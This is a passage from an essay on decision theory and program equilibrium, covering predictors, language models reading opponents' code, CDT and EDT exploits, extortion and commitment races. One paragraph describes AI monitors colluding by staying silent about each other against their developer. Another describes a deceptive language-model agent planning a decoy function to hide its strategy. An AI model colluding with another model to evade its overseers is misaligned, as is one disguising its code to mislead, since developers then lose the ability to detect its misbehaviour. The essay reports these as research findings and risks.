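If a is above about 73%, this is more than the 2 points it would earn by always cooperating. At 100% it earns 3, and Oesterheld's program loses a point every time. So a predictor that relies on simulation needs simulations that the other agent can't reliably recognise. Otherwise it will reward agents for seeming cooperative, even if they actually defect.

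An agent could make itself easier to read by publishing a short program that acts on its behalf, as the owner of a smart contract does. Others would have to check that the program controls what the agent does. They might not need formal proofs to understand the program, since *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

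AI developers don't always want their agents to read and reward each other. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another and report bad behaviour. If both systems would do better by keeping quiet, they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation is collusion against the developer. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with this danger, and treat transparency between agents as something a designer can reduce. A developer who takes their advice will make rewarding predictors rarer among its own agents.

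### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can read strategic code. They asked the models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran each program to check.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy depended little on helpful names in the code. It was 88.0% when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84.2% when they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Gauthier's constrained maximisers needed 75% accuracy in the example where they made up half the population,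 so 88% would be more than enough. But the models only had to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, and a program that cooperates in that case could still cheat anyone who tried to retaliate.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read the other's code while it played. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and after each match both agents saw the other's program and wrote a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and allowed the rest to mislead their opponents whenever it helped.

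The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. One deceptive agent, playing a game of collecting coins on a grid, noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would simulate the opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like an ordinary greedy strategy. The finished program simulated the opponent but left out the decoy. Such a decoy could fool an agent that judges others by a quick look at their code.

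The programs relied on reading each other's code mostly in the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, they gradually simplified into variants of tit for tat, which respond to what the other program has already done. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about predictors than its design suggests, because in a game with many rounds, a follower of CDT can cooperate with tit for tat to get it to cooperate in later rounds.

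Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which types of agent would spread if higher scores meant more copies. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting mixture. This is less encouraging than the result for the eight hand-picked programs, where defection never won from a random start under full transparency.

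They also tested whether language models could avoid the fragility of CliqueBot. The two agents in each pair, both built on DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without seeing each other's code. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. So separately written programs can recognise each other well enough to cooperate. But the researchers had told the agents to write programs of this kind, and both agents used the same model, which probably made the programs more alike than those of two rival companies would be.

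Language models can also help with proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues, and a separate program checked every step. The work took about two months and covered only very short programs. DupocBot would have to search every proof up to its limit before each move, which Duclaux and colleagues consider impractical.

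Readable code may not be enough to produce cooperation if the agents learn by trial and error. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies failed to reach cooperative equilibria. This fits the proof by Bell and colleagues that a learner that rates single actions can't settle on one-boxing when the predictor sees only its policy. Such a learner may never learn to cooperate, even if the programs around it would reward it for doing so.

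## Can adversaries target a publicly known decision procedure?

An agent can use evidence from trade or natural selection to estimate how people in general treat a disposition. Those estimates are little help in an environment that somebody built after learning how she decides. If she follows a published theory, or is a program that anyone can copy, an adversary can work out what she would do in a situation before putting her in it.

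### A trap for every procedure

An adversary can build a trap for any decision procedure that is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same choice, and that always finishes within a known time.

1. He writes down the rules of a game with two boxes, from which the agent may take one.
2. He runs a copy of her procedure on those rules and notes which box it picks.
3. He puts $1,000 in the other box, then shows her the rules and lets her choose.

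The agent always gets the empty box, while anyone who would have picked the other one gets $1,000. The strategy works against CDT, EDT, FDT and theories that nobody has thought of yet, because the adversary uses only the procedure's output. Thinking harder doesn't help the agent, because to simulate the adversary she has to simulate him simulating her, and so on without end. She eventually runs out of time and picks a box, and an adversary with a little more time can work out which one.

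The recent defence of a modified FDT that compared the agent to a company refusing ransoms concedes a version of this problem in a footnote, which says that the theory fails if Omega rewards the theory's followers for choosing their second-best option instead of their best.

So no deterministic procedure does well everywhere. This doesn't favour one theory over another, since each has its own trap. In practice, it matters which traps somebody would pay to build. The adversary in the two-box game keeps his $1,000 but earns nothing. He might build the trap out of spite, or to weaken a competitor. To make money from it, he has to charge the agent for playing, and an agent who understands that he has run her decision procedure should expect an empty box and refuse to pay.

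Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a similar distinction. They set aside environments that pay agents simply for using a rival theory. They are more troubled by cases where an agent could keep what he has but chooses to lose money, because his losses give other people a reason to put him in that position. They argue that CDT agents make such choices.

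### Selling empty boxes to CDT agents

In their example, a buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the predictor was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and the buyer pays $1 for it, so he loses an average of $0.25. Followers of EDT and FDT recognize this and don't buy a box.

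A CDT buyer treats the contents as already fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or nothing, and box 2 contains money if she predicted box 1 or nothing, so

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

The two probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The buyer therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50. After paying, he treats his own purchase as evidence of what the predictor predicted, and agrees with her that the box is worth 75 cents. He could have foreseen this change of mind, but under CDT he buys the box anyway.

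The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy if she puts less money in the boxes. She needs to put in more than $2 to tempt the buyer, but not so much that her mistakes cost more than she earns.

| Seller's accuracy | Money in a filled box | Least the CDT buyer expects to gain | What he loses on average | Loss over a million purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 | about $10,000 |
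| 60% | $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 | $120,000 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $250,000 |
| 100% | $3.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1,000,000 |

Many people are predictable enough for an adversary to target. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

If a seller spends $100,000 on a predictor and makes 25 cents per sale, she needs 400,000 sales to break even, so building one to exploit a single person isn't worthwhile. But a company might run a million copies of one AI agent, and if each copy buys a box, she makes a profit of $150,000. If she has the agent's code, she can run it before each sale to predict its choice and keep the whole dollar it pays.

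She may not need the code. She can sell to one copy, see which box it takes, and fill only the other box when she sells to the rest. This works as long as the copies start in the same state and don't learn what the others bought. She loses 50 cents on average on the first sale, because she has to guess which box the copy will take, and earns a dollar on each later one.

The copies' owner would presumably notice the losses and forbid the purchase, but the agent might not stop by itself. In the discussion of jaek's post, Vaniver warned that an agent that considers mind reading impossible can be exploited indefinitely by a mind reader, while one that can revise this belief will lose only a limited number of times. But the CDT buyer already believes that the seller is right 75% of the time and goes wrong in how he uses that belief, so more evidence of her skill won't help him.

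### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the example so that the buyer is certain to lose. On Monday he learns that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. She offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He knows that he will buy a box if she offers them, and on Monday he can see, as an outsider would, that the purchase will lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers, but he can't rely on himself to refuse the boxes on Tuesday.

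A defender of CDT can reply that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. But a seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict its choices, and it would be odd to conclude that no such program can follow CDT. A defender can also reply that CDT was never meant for people whose choices others can predict. But Newcomb's problem is about such people, and CDT's defenders have always stood by its answer there.

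A third option is to modify the theory. If the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday, he refuses to pay the 20 cents. This doesn't help when the sale is the only decision he faces, since the best plan according to CDT is still to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a buyer who keeps several sets of probabilities in mind, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. He judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, so he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But his caution would cost him money elsewhere. If a stranger hid $3 in one of the boxes without predicting anything, this buyer might leave both, although picking either would gain him 50 cents on average.

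### Selling good news to EDT agents

EDT agents keep their dollar when someone offers them the boxes, but a different predictor can take money from them. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the scheme, called XOR blackmail, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if he wrote to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of the following is true:

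- there are no termites, and she will pay him when she gets the letter;
- there are termites, and she won't pay.

The letter explains this rule. An EDT agent who receives it reasons that her house is certain to be sound if she pays and certain to be infested if she refuses. Paying is much better news, so she pays. But the house either had termites or didn't before he wrote, and paying doesn't change that.

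The effect of the two dispositions is easier to see before any letter arrives. Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites. A homeowner who would pay gets the letter only if her house is sound, so on average she loses

0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

One who would refuse gets the letter only if she has termites, and loses $10,000 on average. Being the paying type costs $990 and prevents no infestations. (Levinstein and Soares charge the payer $1,000 whether or not there are termites, although the predictor wouldn't have written to her if there were. Refusing is better on either calculation.)

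CDT agents refuse because paying doesn't affect the termites. FDT agents refuse because the output of their decision function affects only who receives letters, not the termites. An EDT agent could see this in advance and would bind herself to refuse if she could, but once she has the letter she wants to pay. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) presents another case in which following EDT means managing the news badly, and argues that Newcomb's problem isn't such a case.

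The predictor could run this scheme as a business. If inspecting a house and assessing its owner costs him $200, he makes $790 per EDT agent on average, and he can repeat the scheme with the next rumour. He needs a reputation for honesty, because the owner learns nothing from the letter if she thinks he sends it to everyone. He doesn't need her code, only the knowledge that she follows EDT, whereas the seller of boxes has to know which of the two boxes a CDT agent will pick.

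### Threatening an agent who won't pay

FDT agents refuse the boxes, the letter, and many ordinary threats. Suppose a hacker can lock a company's files, which would cost the company $10,000, and demands $100 to unlock them. If the company refuses, he gains nothing and loses $25 in wasted effort and added risk of arrest. Once he has locked the files, a CDT agent pays, since $100 is less than $10,000. An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision function output "refuse". If the hacker can predict her and attacks only those who will pay, he would have left her alone, so she refuses.

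He has good reason to be selective. When he thinks a target will pay with probability s, an attack earns him

100s − 25(1 − s),

which is positive only if s is more than 20%. So he avoids known refusers, but only if he can identify them. If he can't, he will attack everyone whenever more than a fifth of companies pay. A lone refuser among payers then gets no protection from her policy.

The same is true if some hackers don't care whom they attack. Suppose every hacker attacks payers, and a fraction f of them also attack refusers. Per hacker, a payer loses $100 and a refuser loses an average of $10,000f, so refusing is the better policy only if f is below 1%. This threshold is the demand divided by the threatened harm. In one of Schwarz's objections to FDT, a victim can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, refusing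 is the better policy only if refusers are threatened less than a millionth as often as payers.

An FDT agent who knows these figures has no reason to refuse to pay a hacker who would have attacked her whatever she was disposed to do, because refusing wouldn't have kept him away. But this gives hackers a reason to become indiscriminate. One could release a program that locks every machine it reaches and can't predict how anyone will respond. If FDT agents pay the ransom, writing such programs is profitable, so an FDT agent might refuse to pay these as well, to discourage their authors. That policy is good if the authors predicted her response before they wrote the program, and bad otherwise.

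### Bomb as a ransom demand

The modified version of FDT treats MacAskill's Bomb case as an attack of this kind. Going Right and losing $100 corresponds to paying the ransom, and going Left to refusing it.

The argument depends on how the predictor's note about the bomb can be reliable. If she writes the note before predicting what the agent will do, it carries no information about the bomb. To make the note true, she has to predict what the agent would do *after reading it*, and leave both the note and the bomb only if the agent would go Right. So she leaves the note for people who would obey it, just as a selective hacker sends demands to people who would pay.

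The comparison works only if we add to MacAskill's story that the predictor loses something when the agent refuses, which would give the predictor a motive for sparing refusers. MacAskill's predictor has no such motive and doesn't need one, because the story stipulates what she does. So the comparison explains why someone might want a policy of refusing in real life, but it doesn't answer a critic who says the agent in Bomb is throwing her life away.

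One defender of FDT replied to the critic by applying MacAskill's constraint, Guaranteed Payoffs, to an ordinary bet. You win $2 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $1 if it lands tails, and nobody can make you pay. After tails, you are certain that paying will leave you $1 poorer, so the constraint rules out paying. Anyone who can predict this won't bet with you, so following the constraint makes you miss a gamble worth 50 cents on average. But an agent who breaks the constraint loses only $1 in this bet, while in Bomb she dies, and many people will find the first loss much easier to accept.

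If the agent values her life at $10 million, going Left is the better policy as long as the predictor's error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. MacAskill's predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. But against an extortionist who misjudges one target in a hundred, a policy of refusing would cost her $100,000 on average, while a policy of paying would cost $99. Under FDT, she should then pay, so even people who accept FDT can't conclude from Bomb that they should never give in to extortion.

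### Who commits first?

Nicolas Macé, a contributor to LessWrong, describes a decision problem involving a perfect predictor as a game in which the agent moves first. The predictor in effect sees her move and makes the best reply to it. Game theorists call the agent the leader and the predictor the follower. An FDT agent does well against a selective hacker because she leads. Her refusal is settled, so the best he can do is go elsewhere. An extortionist does better if he can take the lead by committing to carry out his threat before he considers how she will respond. She then has to choose between paying and suffering the harm.

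Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI risk, named this the commitment races problem. He warned that agents may rush into commitments before thinking enough about each other, and that this can be disastrous.

A simple bargain shows how the race can hurt everyone in it. Two agents have $100 to divide, and will split it evenly if neither has committed to anything. Each can commit, before finding out what the other has done, to accepting no less than $90. If only one does, the other gives in and takes $10. If both do, there is no deal and they get nothing. Let x be the probability that the other agent has committed. Then

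committing is worth 90(1 − x)

waiting is worth 10x + 50(1 − x).

Committing is better when x is below 80%. If both agents reason this way, the stable result is that each commits 80% of the time. They clash in 64% of cases, and each earns $18 on average instead of the $50 she could have had.

Choosing by policy doesn't remove the problem. A UDT agent acts as though she had committed before learning anything, which gives her an advantage over an opponent who waits to see what she does. But two UDT agents can each treat the other as the follower. If each agent's prior makes it likely that the other will give in, both refuse, and neither reconsiders after seeing the other refuse.

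Program equilibrium avoids this clash when each program can read the other and respond to what it finds. For example, two such programs could agree to split the money evenly. The clash comes from commitments that ignore the other side, and an agent gains from such a commitment only if the other side still responds to it.

### What the defences cost

An agent can choose at random to protect herself from adversaries who predict her choices. In the first trap, a player who tosses a coin finds the $1,000 half the time. A buyer who tosses a coin to choose between the $1 boxes finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But the seller may be able to predict that a buyer will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land, and she can respond by leaving both boxes empty. An EDT or FDT buyer would then buy neither.

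CDT agents don't value this defence properly. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting there. For $1, a merchant offers him a coin whose outcome Death can't predict. If he values his life at $1,000, the even chance of survival he gets by tossing the coin is worth $500, or $499 after paying for it. Without the coin, he will certainly die. But if he follows CDT, he reasons that Death will be in one city or the other, so at least one city gives him an even chance or better, worth $500 or more. He therefore doesn't buy the coin, and Death kills him in the city he chooses.

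It is also hard for a computer program to make unpredictable choices. Programs usually generate random numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, and anyone who knows that number can reproduce them. The agent therefore needs a secret starting number or a physical source of noise. An agent that randomizes also loses the benefits of being predictable. For example, a bank won't lend to someone who decides whether to repay by flipping a coin.

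Keeping the procedure private helps more when the adversary needs to know a detail, such as which of two similar boxes the agent prefers, than when he only needs to know which theory she follows. Even if their code is secret, an EDT agent will still pay for good news and a CDT agent will still pay a hacker who has locked her files. Behaviour also reveals private details, since the seller can learn a copy's preference from a single sale. Secret code also rules out the cooperation that FairBots achieve by reading each other's code.

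An agent may be able to avoid much of this disadvantage by publishing some of her rules and hiding others. A lender doesn't need to know how she breaks ties between boxes to trust her with a loan. She could publish a short program that handles her loans and promises, and keep secret the random seed she uses to break ties.

**Varying the procedure between copies** stops an adversary from learning about all of them by watching one. If each copy breaks ties in its own way, a seller who has watched the first can only guess what the second will do, and she loses 50 cents per sale on average. But copies that differ in more important ways can't count on each other to cooperate. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will do the same, and so cooperate, but this argument weakens as the agents diverge. The developer also has to test every version. Here too, it makes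 sense to vary the details and keep the main principles fixed, but this doesn't protect a million EDT agents who would all answer the same letter.

**Refusing to reward threats** removes the profit from threatening if threateners can tell who refuses. The agent still suffers harm from those who can't tell or don't care, and in the hacking example this harm outweighs the benefit once they make up more than 1% of hackers. She doesn't have to refuse every time, because an attack is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 20%. She could pay one demand in ten and still not be worth attacking.

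She also has to decide what counts as a threat. A reasonable test is whether the other party would still do the harmful thing if he were sure she wouldn't give in. A hacker wouldn't lock a company's files if he knew it would never pay, so locking them is a threat. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem would leave the man in the desert if she knew he would never pay, so her offer of a lift isn't a threat, and he should accept it.

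Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. Someone who insists on $90 out of $100 would rather have an even split than no deal, and he makes his demand only because he expects it to work. An agent who always gives in invites such demands, but if she never gives in, she gets nothing from anyone who has already committed. If she accepts 55% of the time, the other party expects 0.55 × $90 = $49.50, less than the $50 he would get by asking for half, so he has no reason to demand $90 if he can predict her. If he can't predict her, or committed before he tried to, she gets $5.50 on average instead of the $10 she would get by always accepting, and 45% of their deals fall through.
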